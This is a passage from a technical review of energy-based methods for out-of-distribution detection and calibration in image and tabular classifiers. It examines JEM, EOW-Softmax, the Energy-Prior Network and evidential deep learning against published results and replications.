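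The method raised test error only slightly on CIFAR-10, from 5.6% with ordinary training to 5.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the error rose from 23.3% to 25.9%, which fits less well with the paper's description of the method as having no loss in test accuracy. The method also did not improve on outlier exposure at detecting unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar, its AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.953 for outlier exposure.

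Meinke and colleagues replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a second ReLU network, a discriminator that estimates $p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)$, and kept the rule that mixes the classifier's output with a uniform prediction. The discriminator's output-layer weights are all negative and its last hidden activations cannot be negative, so if any of those activations keeps growing along a ray, the output falls without limit. Then $p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)$ tends to 0 and every class probability tends to $1/K$. The proof assumes that at least one activation keeps growing, which held in every case they checked.

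Their discriminator also limits the confidence near a given outlier, for any change of up to 0.01 in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It lowers accuracy only slightly, from 95.01% to 94.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.38% to 77.16% on CIFAR-100. The limits are loose. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar, the AUROC was 0.983 on unaltered images, but its guaranteed value under the worst permitted changes was 0.533. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the two figures were 0.915 and 0.197. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including their own, can guarantee a useful false positive rate under such changes.

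## Experiments that train the classifier as a model of its own inputs

The joint energy-based model (JEM) of Grathwohl and colleagues is an ordinary image classifier with an extra training term that makes its energy follow the density of the training images. It needs no collected outliers, because the network generates its own contrasting inputs. With perfect training, JEM and an ordinary classifier would give the same class probabilities, so only experiments can show whether the extra term makes a real network less overconfident. The results suggest that it often does on familiar images. The evidence is much weaker for unfamiliar images, and the density that JEM learns is a poor way to detect them.

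### The training loop

JEM maximises the joint likelihood of an image and its label, which splits into two parts:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

Maximising the first part is the same as minimising the usual cross-entropy, which the network can compute exactly. The second part needs the likelihood gradient given earlier, which requires samples from the model. Because a sampler that stops after finitely many steps gives a biased gradient, Grathwohl and colleagues chose this split to keep the classification term exact. When they instead tried the split $\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y)$, which has no exact classification term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 30.1%.

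Each update of the network has five steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled images, add slight noise to them and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Choose a starting point for each sample. With probability 0.95 it comes from a replay buffer, a store of 10,000 earlier samples. Otherwise it is an image of uniform random pixels.
3. Move each starting point through 20 Langevin steps, each of which follows the gradient towards lower energy and adds a little noise.
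4. Compute the density loss $E(x)-E(\hat x)$, where $x$ is a training image and $\hat x$ a finished sample. (The published pseudo-code prints this loss with the opposite sign.)
5. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses, and return the samples to the buffer.

The buffer makes the short runs workable by letting a chain of samples continue from one update to the next. With a 5% chance of restarting at each update, a chain lasts 20 updates on average, or about 400 Langevin steps. Without a buffer, Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 steps per update to train stably, and even those models eventually diverged.

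The procedure only loosely samples from the model's distribution. Langevin dynamics ties the noise to the step size, and the step size used here requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01, because noise at the correct ratio overwhelms the gradient. The resulting updates are close to gradient descent on the energy, and the usual theorems about convergence to the model's distribution no longer apply. On CIFAR-10, images from recently started chains almost always looked like frogs and those from old chains like cars, whereas a correct sampler would produce the same mixture of classes however long the chain had run.

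### How the samples affect confidence

Adding the two losses shows what joint training changes. The cross-entropy on a training image is $-f_y(x)+\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$. The density loss contains $E(x)$, which is minus the same log-sum-exp, so the two cancel and leave

$$L=-f_y(x)+\log\sum_k e^{f_k(\hat x)}$$

On a training image, the objective now depends only on the logit of the correct class. The term that lowers the logits applies to the samples instead, where it tends to flatten the prediction, as an energy penalty on outliers does.

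This suggests why JEM is better calibrated. An ordinary network that already classifies its training images correctly can keep reducing its cross-entropy by making its logits larger, which makes it more and more confident. In JEM, making the logits larger lowers the loss much less. If the samples resemble the training images, their logits grow too, and the second term cancels most of the gain from the first.

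By the same reasoning, there is little reason to expect the classifier to be uncertain far from the training data. Langevin steps lead towards low energy, so the samples end up where the model already assigns high probability. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, retrained JEM on CIFAR-10 and found recognisable objects in the replay buffer by the sixth pass through the training data. No samples end up near an unfamiliar image whose energy is already high, so nothing in the loss directly affects the network's confidence there. If the network wrongly assigns low energy to an unfamiliar region, training on samples from that region can correct the mistake, but only if a chain reaches it.

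### The original results

JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for a standard network of the same design. Most of this gap arose because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using the other images in the batch. Without it, the same network reached 93.6% with ordinary training, so the density term accounts for 0.7 points of the gap. On CIFAR-100, JEM reached 72.2% and an ordinary classifier of the same architecture reached 74.2%.

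Grathwohl and colleagues described JEM as nearly perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary classifier was badly overconfident. A replication found a large improvement too, but a less perfect one. Piland, Sweet and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Generative Energy Based Models*, modified the original code and trained five models of each kind. They report these expected calibration errors, with standard errors over the five models:

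| Training data | Ordinary classifier | JEM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 ± 0.1% | 4.1 ± 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.7 ± 0.4% | 8.1 ± 3.2% |

The improvement on CIFAR-100 is far larger than its standard error, but the one on CIFAR-10 could be chance. The JEM figures also vary a lot between runs. A standard error of 3.2 over five models corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a single JEM model could easily score almost perfectly or not much better than moderately.

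Both comparisons test JEM against a classifier with uncorrected confidence. Dividing the logits by a constant chosen on held-out images often improves calibration with almost no extra computation, and neither comparison shows whether JEM is better calibrated than a classifier corrected this way. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that JEM needs no extra data for calibration, which is an advantage when labels are scarce. In a test with only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, they used the remaining images without labels in the density term. Calibration improved noticeably, but accuracy did not.

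For detection, Grathwohl and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and compared several scores. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | JEM, softmax confidence | JEM, density | JEM, density gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
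| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant images | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

JEM's density did well by the standards of generative models at the time. Glow, a model that computes exact densities, scored 0.05 on house numbers, meaning it nearly always gave them a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. But the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier, with no density training, scored 0.93 on the same task and beat JEM's density on every set except faces and noise.

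In the row for uniform noise, JEM's density separates noise from CIFAR-10 images perfectly, but its softmax confidence is higher on a noise image than on a CIFAR-10 image 59% of the time. Since JEM is right on 93% of CIFAR-10 test images and probably confident on most of them, it must also be confident on much of the noise. Joint training raised the energy of noise without making the model's predictions on it uncertain, which the mathematics in the previous section allows.

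Another of their experiments seems to conflict with this result. Starting from noise, Grathwohl and colleagues changed an image step by step until a network classified it as a car with a probability above 0.9. An ordinary classifier gave that probability to unstructured noise, whereas the images that reached it with JEM had visible features of cars. The two results may concern different inputs, since the search moves away from its starting noise, or JEM may confidently assign noise to some other class. The paper does not report which class JEM assigned to noise images.

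The last column of the table comes from a score that Grathwohl and colleagues proposed to deal with typicality. If a region of high density is too small to hold much probability, the density should change steeply around it. Their score is therefore minus the length of the log-density's gradient, $-\lVert\partial\log p(x)/\partial x\rVert$, which equals minus the length of the energy gradient. The score outperformed JEM's density on every set except noise, where both were perfect, but it did worse than ordinary softmax confidence on house numbers and CIFAR-100.

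JEM's density also depends on features that have little to do with how familiar an image is. Of the images JEM generated, the 100 with the highest density were all cars. Within each class, the highest-density images had a centred object on a white background, and the lowest-density ones had colourful backgrounds such as forest. A density threshold would therefore tend to reject a frog among leaves before a car on a white background, although both are ordinary CIFAR-10 subjects.

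### Instability, cost and attempted repairs

JEM's models regularly diverged during training. Grathwohl and colleagues traced many of these failures to the replay buffer, which occasionally supplied a sample with far higher energy than the rest. That sample's gradient could be orders of magnitude larger than those of the other samples, large enough to ruin the network in one update. The researchers tried limiting gradient size, limiting energies and discarding atypical samples, but none of these stabilised training without harming the results. Lowering the learning rate or taking more Langevin steps helped, though both slow training. Restarting from a saved checkpoint with a new random seed also helped.

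Piland and colleagues had similar trouble. Only about half of their JEM runs finished, so their calibration figures describe only those runs. Training a JEM model took them 85 hours on one graphics card, compared with 7.5 hours for an ordinary classifier. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper's abstract, which says the approach "adds little overhead compared to standard classification training". Each Langevin step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training update, so running 20 steps per update makes training much slower.

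Several later methods are meant to replace or improve the sampler. VERA (2021) trains a second network adversarially to produce samples directly. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to remove the sampling loop. JEM++ (2021) keeps a loop but drops the noise. According to Piland and colleagues, its developers found the noise unimportant and treated training as a contest in which one side searches for low-energy inputs and the other adjusts the network. SADA-JEM (2023) changes the architecture and keeps Langevin sampling.

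A 2026 method called DAT uses a bounded search without noise, in two stages of training. Knopov reports that it reached a Fréchet inception distance of about 9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.4 for the original JEM. This distance measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The improvement is strong evidence that the original sampler limited image quality. It is not direct evidence about uncertainty, because a network can generate convincing images and still classify unfamiliar ones with confidence.

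Knopov's own experiment changed only the sampler, replacing the original with a predictor-corrector sampler, which alternates steps without noise and steps with noise. In the theory behind this sampler, the noise shrinks over time. JEM's noise is constant, which would make the predictor step zero, so Knopov used a plain gradient step instead. Two runs used this sampler and two used the original, all with 40 gradient evaluations per update.

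All four runs diverged between epochs 115 and 132 of a planned 150. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) In the two runs with a complete record of the last epoch, the average energy of the samples jumped from about −0.3 to between 37 and 38, while the average energy of the training images rose only to about 1 or less. This is consistent with Grathwohl and colleagues' explanation that an outlier in the buffer causes divergence, but Knopov had not kept the records needed to identify the sample. The learning rate had already reached its lowest scheduled value in every run, so reducing it on schedule was not enough to prevent divergence.

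Before they diverged, the two runs with the original sampler matched the published accuracy closely, at 92.88% and 92.45%. Detection was another matter. Both runs had the same settings and differed only in their random seed, and their AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers by energy moved as follows:

| Epoch | Run 1 accuracy | Run 1 AUROC | Run 2 accuracy | Run 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
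| 25 | 89.8% | 0.486 | 89.1% | 0.348 |
| 45 | 89.9% | 0.424 | 90.9% | 0.338 |
| 65 | 92.2% | 0.558 | 92.6% | 0.544 |
| 85 | 92.1% | 0.418 | 92.2% | 0.522 |
| 105 | 92.9% | 0.568 | 92.4% | 0.580 |

A score below 0.5 means that house numbers tend to have lower energy than inputs from the training distribution, so the detector is worse than guessing. Run 1 fell back below 0.5 at epoch 115, while run 2 reached its best score, 0.608, at epoch 120. Neither run reached the published 0.67. Accuracy hardly changed from epoch 65 on, so choosing a checkpoint by accuracy would not have shown how well the energy separated house numbers from the training distribution.

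The ranking is fragile because the average energies are so close. At epoch 105 of run 1, they were −0.259 for CIFAR-10 and −0.205 for house numbers. An ordinary classifier's energies can differ by several units between such images, as in Liu and colleagues' example of a house number. Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that JEM "consistently assigns higher likelihoods to in-distribution data", but Knopov concludes that this depends on the seed. Two runs are too few to establish how often the ranking fails, but they show that it is not reliable. Results were better for the other unfamiliar sets, from about 0.63 for CIFAR-100 to 0.79 for a set of resized scenes.

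The new sampler made no clear difference. Its AUROC, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, was 0.006 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.016. The original sampler was ahead at epoch 90, but the new one was ahead at epoch 105. Knopov estimates that showing that the two samplers are equivalent within 0.01 would take about 12 runs of each, or about 680 hours on an A100 GPU. Few published comparisons between JEM variants are likely to have had that much statistical power.

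Knopov also tried running 20 sampler steps on each test image before measuring its energy. This lowered the AUROC in every case. For house numbers at epoch 105 of run 1, it fell from 0.568 to 0.500, which is chance. The sampler may move both familiar and unfamiliar images into low-energy regions, which would remove the energy difference that the detector relies on.

### Is the density responsible for better calibration?

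JEM's calibration improved much more clearly than its detection, and that raises the possibility that the improvement has little to do with modelling the density. Piland and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They removed the sampler and replaced the density loss with a penalty on the length of the energy gradient at the training images:

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial E(x)}{\partial x}\right\rVert=\left\lVert\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x}\right\rVert$$

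They reasoned that samples that have settled at low energy should have a small gradient, and that training images should resemble such samples. JEM's networks had smaller gradients at their training images than ordinary networks did. The new loss therefore directly penalizes large gradients at training images, giving the penalty and the cross-entropy equal weight.

The resulting models had an ECE of 1.8 ± 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 ± 1.7% on CIFAR-100, at least as good as JEM, and training took 15 hours per model instead of 85. For a confident prediction, the sum is nearly equal to the gradient of the top logit, so the penalty mainly stops that logit from changing steeply around the training images. It uses no unlikely inputs, and it doesn't raise the energy away from the training images or train the network to recognize rare inputs. The models may be less overconfident simply because they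 are smoother.

This does not prove that JEM works in the same way, because different causes can have the same effect, but it does show that better calibration on familiar images is poor evidence for a good density model. The penalty also doesn't guarantee any change in the class probabilities, because a network could flatten its energy around each training image by adding the same suitable amount to all its logits, which leaves those probabilities unchanged.

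D'Hondt and colleagues ran experiments on tabular data that help to separate the possible causes. They used 29 datasets, 24 with at most 2,000 rows and five several times larger, and ran five random seeds on each. They trained an ordinary network and two forms of JEM with the same architecture and number of updates. One form of JEM used Langevin steps for numerical columns and redrew each categorical value from the model's probabilities for it.

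The other form used energy discrepancy, a loss that needs no chain of samples during training. It perturbs each training row to produce $M$ altered copies $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_M$ and minimises

$$\log\Bigl[w+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{E(x)-E(\hat x_j)}\Bigr]$$

where $w$ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable. The loss falls when the real row has lower energy than its copies. In these experiments, each numerical value in a copy differed from the original by noise with a standard deviation of about 0.28, on a scale where the column itself has a standard deviation of about 1. The copies therefore stay close to the data, and the loss puts no direct constraint on the energy farther out.

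The table shows the results with each method's learning rate, which turns out to matter for reading them:

| Training | Learning rate | Small tables: accuracy | Small tables: ECE | Large tables: accuracy | Large tables: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.001 | 82.2% | 0.146 | 85.3% | 0.019 |
| JEM, energy discrepancy | 0.0005 | 82.9% | 0.121 | 85.4% | 0.015 |
| JEM, Langevin sampling | 0.0001 | 83.2% | 0.077 | 82.7% | 0.042 |

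On small tabular datasets, both forms of JEM were better calibrated than the ordinary network and slightly more accurate. On large ones, training with energy discrepancy made little difference, and training with Langevin sampling made results worse. d'Hondt and colleagues conclude that the density term seems to act as a regulariser on small datasets, limiting how closely the network fits its training data.

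The different learning rates could instead explain the results. All three networks trained for 2,000 updates of 256 rows each, without early stopping, dropout or weight decay. On a small table, that amounts to 400 or more passes through the training data, enough for severe overfitting. The network with the lowest learning rate was the best calibrated on small tables and the least accurate on large ones, perhaps only because it changes least in 2,000 updates. d'Hondt and colleagues warn that the lack of safeguards against overfitting may have influenced their results.

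A third energy-based network can be compared with the energy-discrepancy JEM without this problem, because both had the same learning rate. It treated the label as another column and used no cross-entropy. On small tables its ECE was 0.068, against 0.121 for that JEM, although its accuracy was about one percentage point lower. On large tables both its ECE and its accuracy were worse. Cross-entropy therefore seems to cause much of the overconfidence on small datasets, and reducing its share of the loss or removing it helps, whatever replaces it.

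XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, had an ECE of 0.056 on the small tables and 0.010 on the large ones, lower than any of the energy-based networks. These results give little reason to choose JEM for someone who only wants calibrated predictions on a table. Energy discrepancy did reduce the computation needed for the density term. With four copies per row, training took about a hundredth of the computation of Langevin sampling with 20 steps on the large tables, and about a third on small numerical ones. The study did not test whether the models could detect unfamiliar rows.

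In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weight of $\alpha$ on the density term and $1-\alpha$ on the classification term, using eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Because the two terms' gradients can differ by orders of magnitude, they rescaled the density term at each update so that its gradient matched the classification term's in size. They kept the architecture and data fixed, so this is a cleaner test of the objective than a comparison of separate methods.

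Chang Ortega and colleagues compared the network's uncertainty with disagreement among people. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, so an image that most people call a cat and some call a dog has a spread of labels. They computed the cross-entropy between these human label distributions and the network's class probabilities. Averaged over three seeds, the match was best at $\alpha=0.8$, which puts much more weight on density than on classification. Pure classification and pure density modelling both did worse.

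This result concerns label uncertainty on familiar images. A network could match human uncertainty about cats and dogs perfectly and still classify an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence. The experiment also doesn't establish what caused the result, because raising $\alpha$ both reduces the weight of cross-entropy and strengthens the density term. If an ordinary classifier is too confident, almost anything that softens its predictions will bring them closer to a spread of human answers. An ordinary classifier with its logits divided by a well-chosen constant would be a useful control.

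Chang Ortega and colleagues also trained joint models on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger. Density training on raw pixels would have taken too much computation, so they first compressed each image with a separate pretrained network. Training on the compressed images still took up to five days per model on one graphics processor. On altered ImageNet photographs, models with an intermediate $\alpha$ made errors more like those of people than models at either extreme. The experiment measured accuracy and agreement under covariate shift but did not test calibration or detection of new classes. For those two questions, the image evidence on JEM described here comes from CIFAR photographs 32 pixels wide, with at most five models per method. This is enough evidence to support a large effect, such as the drop in calibration error on CIFAR-100, but not to settle differences of a few hundredths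 in AUROC.

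## Experiments that give the classifier a separate output for unfamiliarity

JEM uses the same $K$ logits to represent an image's class and its familiarity, but the softmax discards the information about familiarity. Two methods from 2021 change the output layer so that an unfamiliar input directly lowers the class probabilities. EOW-Softmax adds an output that competes with the classes for probability, and the Energy-Prior Network uses the energy to limit how far a prediction can be from uniform.

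### An extra output that competes with the classes

Wang and colleagues introduced EOW-Softmax, short for Energy-based Open-World Softmax, in 2021. The network has $K+1$ logits, and the softmax runs over all of them:

$$h_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The last output is meant to rise on unfamiliar inputs. Since the outputs must sum to 1, whatever it gains the classes lose. Here is a made-up three-class example in which the class logits stay at 4, 0 and 0:

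| Extra logit | Top class | Each other class | Extra output | Sum over the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.948 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.491 | 0.009 | 0.491 | 0.509 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.877 | 0.123 |

The top class stays 55 times as probable as either of the others, so the predicted label doesn't change. But its probability falls well below one third, the lowest confidence an ordinary three-class softmax can give.

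The training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\bigl[-\log h_y(x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x\sim p_{\bar\theta}}\bigl[-\log h_{K+1}(\hat x)\bigr]$$

where $p_{\bar\theta}$ is the model's own density, with its parameters frozen during each update. The second term teaches the network to assign its own samples to the extra output, so the method needs no real outliers. Wang and colleagues draw the samples with Langevin dynamics in feature space, which is much cheaper than sampling pixels.

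Their theoretical result is that the sum of the $K$ class scores, $s(x)$, becomes proportional to the data density $p(x)$. The first term of the loss, $-\log h_y$, splits into $-\log(h_y/s)$, which is ordinary cross-entropy over the known classes, and $-\log s$, which raises $s$ on training inputs. The second term lowers $s$ on samples. Maximum-likelihood training of a model with energy $E(x)=-\log s(x)$ has the same two effects on $s$. If the model's density $e^{-E(x)}/Z$ comes to match the data density, then $s(x)=Z\,p(x)$.

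The argument works only with the minus sign in $E=-\log s$. With $E=\log s$, the model's density would be highest where the class scores are lowest, and matching that density to the data would make $s$ inversely proportional to $p(x)$. The published definition and proof seem to use opposite signs for the energy.

Even with the right sign, the proportionality is an idealisation, because the gradient on each sample includes a factor $\lambda s/(1-s)$ that maximum likelihood does not have. For a perfectly flexible network, the two terms balance where $p(x)$ is proportional to $s^2/(1-s)$. The class scores still rise with density, but at low densities a hundredfold drop in density lowers them only about tenfold. And because the samples are features, the scores track the density of the network's features, so an unfamiliar image with familiar features would not be flagged.

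The extra output also gives no guarantee far from the data. A ReLU network with $K+1$ outputs is still a ReLU network with a softmax, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies. Along almost every ray, the probability of one output approaches 1, and the architecture does not ensure that this is the extra output.

### How much of the calibration gain comes from density?

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with five random seeds each. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error fell from 19.1% to 1.08%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it fell from 25.2% to 3.45%. Both effects are larger than the one Piland and colleagues measured for JEM on CIFAR-100.

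These experiments don't establish that the extra output tracks density. Suppose a classifier is right 75% of the time with an average confidence of 0.94. If the extra output took a fifth of the probability on every familiar image, the average confidence would drop to 0.75 and most of the calibration error would probably disappear, even if the output didn't vary with the input.

The weight $\lambda$ can act as this kind of control. Wherever samples are as common as training inputs, the best value of $s$ is $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.91 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.5 for $\lambda=1$. Wang and colleagues ran an ablation over the weight, but its results partly reflect which setting happens to bring average confidence in line with accuracy.

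The natural control is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out images. Wang and colleagues included it, but they took the held-out images from the temperature-scaled classifier's training data, so that classifier learned from fewer examples. This makes the comparison less informative than it looks.

One further test measured accuracy among predictions above a confidence threshold, with unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN (the house numbers) mixed in. An unfamiliar image that passes the threshold counts as an error, so to do well the classifier has to lower its confidence more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. A second test measured calibration under covariate shift, using CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-100 test images. Wang and colleagues concluded that their method improved calibration more than existing methods did. The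 threshold test is the more relevant evidence for the claim about density.

*Dual Energy-Based Model with Open-World Uncertainty Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on this idea. It introduces DEBO, a method that puts a dual-purpose output space inside a single classifier and trains it with one energy-based objective.

### Energy as the strength of a prediction

Elflein's (2021) master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, introduces the Energy-Prior Network (EPN), which builds on networks that output a Dirichlet distribution. The EPN keeps $K$ logits but changes how it converts them to probabilities.

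A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, with one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. The average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters and measures how concentrated the distribution is. With parameters (1, 1, 1), every list of three probabilities is equally likely. With (100, 100, 100), nearly all the probability lies close to the list (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Both give an average of one third per class, but the first suits an input about which nothing is known and the second suits an input known to be ambiguous.

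Earlier networks of this type, called prior networks, set $\alpha_k=e^{f_k(x)}$ and were trained on a set of outliers to learn where the distribution should be flat. Elflein starts from the fact that their $\alpha_0$ is $\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which equals $e^{-E(x)}$. This same quantity is the unnormalised density in JEM and the strength of the evidence in prior networks. Density training can therefore set the strength without an outlier set.

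The EPN also adds 1 to every parameter, so that $\alpha_k=1+e^{f_k(x)}$ and the prediction becomes

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{1+e^{f_k(x)}}{K+e^{-E(x)}}$$

With that small change, adding a constant to every logit changes the prediction as well as the energy:

| Logits | Energy | Softmax confidence | EPN confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | −5.02 | 0.976 | 0.963 |
| 0, −4, −5 | −0.02 | 0.976 | 0.497 |
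| −5, −9, −10 | 4.98 | 0.976 | 0.335 |

In an EPN, no class probability can exceed $(1+e^{-E})/(K+e^{-E})$, so a sufficiently high energy forces an uncertain prediction. With ten classes, the cap is 0.94 at an energy of −5, 0.48 at −2 and 0.18 at 0.

The objective has three parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(x)+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\beta)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\bigr)-\lambda\,H\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(e^{f(x)})\bigr)$$

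The first part is density training. One version, EPN-M, uses Langevin samples, and the other, EPN-V, uses VERA's learned generator. The second part measures the divergence between the network's Dirichlet and a target with $\beta_k=1$ for every wrong class and $\beta_y=K+e^{-E(x)}$ for the right one. Because the target borrows the network's own current strength, it mainly directs evidence to the right class and leaves the amount to the density term. The third part rewards entropy to keep the distribution smooth. (The thesis prints the first part without the logarithm and the third with a plus sign, which would sharpen the distribution if $\lambda$ is positive.)

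If the energy keeps rising with distance from the data, every $\alpha_k$ tends to 1 and the prediction tends to uniform. Elflein assumes that the energy does keep rising, arguing that the density objectives are consistent in the limit, and this held in the experiments. He also proves it for a network whose last-layer weights are negative, like those of Meinke and colleagues' discriminator, under the same condition on the activations.

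### What the Energy-Prior Network achieved

Elflein measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, counting familiar inputs as positives. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a random score gives 50 and the worst possible ranking gives 30.7. The table shows results for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The EPN rows use the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution as the score.

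| Method | Japanese characters | Digits | Letters | Noise | Unscaled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 97.5 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 33.7 |
| Energy margin loss | 100.0 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 82.7 | 30.7 |
| Prior network | 96.7 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 71.1 |
| JEM | 48.9 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 67.4 | 95.1 |
| EPN-M | 94.2 | 93.4 | 87.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| EPN-V | 95.0 | 85.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 100.0 |

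The last column uses the same Japanese characters, but with pixel values up to 255 instead of 1. These inputs lie very far from the training data, and the EPN separates them perfectly. The energy margin loss gets the worst possible score because it gave essentially all of them lower energy than the clothing.

On the more ordinary sets, the EPN has no consistent advantage, even over a plain classifier. Elflein expected it to beat the prior network clearly, but it did so only on the unscaled pixels. The comparison also favored the EPN, because the methods that need training outliers were given only uniform noise. Elflein chose noise because a real outlier set may not be available. That is reasonable, but the result doesn't show how the EPN compares with those methods when one is available.

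An ablation supports the density term more clearly. On a table of sensor readings with two classes held out, removing the term barely changed accuracy but lowered the detection score from 95.6 to 78.9 for the held-out classes and from 100.0 to 42.1 for noise.

EPN-M and EPN-V were very poorly calibrated on images. On CIFAR-10, their ECEs were 17.3% and 68.8%, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary classifier and 2.6% for JEM. EPN-V was underconfident, whereas classifiers are usually overconfident. It was right 83% of the time, so its average confidence must have been about 15%, barely above the 10% of a uniform guess.

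Elflein traces the EPN's poor calibration to the normalising constant $Z$. Density training determines only the differences in energy between inputs, because any constant added to all the energies is absorbed into $Z$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves a softmax's probabilities unchanged, but it changes the EPN's, so the EPN's confidence depends on an energy level that density training leaves arbitrary. Dividing the logits by a number chosen on validation data largely repaired the calibration of EPN-V on CIFAR-10. However, this uses familiar data to set the scale of the evidence for all inputs, and the thesis does not show how confident the rescaled network is on unfamiliar ones.

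On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the EPN stayed more accurate than the other methods, and its confidence fell as the corruption grew. But its density failed to detect the strongest attack Elflein tried, which can change every pixel by a limited amount. The attacked images almost always ranked as more familiar than the originals, with detection scores of about 34.

### Does a Dirichlet output measure uncertainty?

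Evidential deep learning (2018) also trains a network to output a Dirichlet distribution, usually without density training or outliers. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, gives its Dirichlet parameters the same form as the EPN's, $\alpha_k=1+e^{f_k(x)}$, and measures model uncertainty by the vacuity, $K/\alpha_0$. The vacuity equals $K/(K+e^{-E(x)})$, so it ranks inputs exactly as the energy does.

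The original loss averages the squared error of the class probabilities over the Dirichlet, and adds a penalty for departing from the flat one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\bigl[\lVert\pi-e_y\rVert^2\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr)$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what losses of this kind teach a perfectly flexible network with unlimited data. The answer is simplest when $-\log\pi_y$ replaces the squared error. If the true class probabilities at $x$ are $\eta_k(x)$, averaging over the labels turns the loss into

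$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Dir}(1+\eta(x)/\lambda)\bigr)+\text{constant}$$

and so the best parameters are $\alpha_k=1+\eta_k(x)/\lambda$. The total strength is $K+1/\lambda$ at every input the training distribution can produce, common or rare. Neither the density nor the number of training examples appears in it. With the squared error the target has no simple formula, but it is just as fixed.

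Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasingly large samples of real data. Accuracy rose, but the measured model uncertainty hardly changed when it should have shrunk. The measured data uncertainty changed with $\lambda$, although it should depend only on the data.

The formula also affects calibration, because even when an input's label is certain, the best confidence is $(1+1/\lambda)/(K+1/\lambda)$, which is below 1. With ten classes, that is 0.18 for $\lambda=1$, 0.92 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.999 for $\lambda=0.0001$.

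Shen and colleagues argue that these methods often detect unfamiliar inputs well because they are energy-based detectors in a different notation. If the energy is defined as $-\log\alpha_0$, training toward strength $1/\lambda$ on familiar inputs and a flat Dirichlet on outliers resembles training with the energy margin loss, with thresholds $m_{\mathrm{in}}=\log\lambda$ and $m_{\mathrm{out}}=-\log K$. For ten classes and $\lambda=0.0001$, these thresholds are −9.2 and −2.3.

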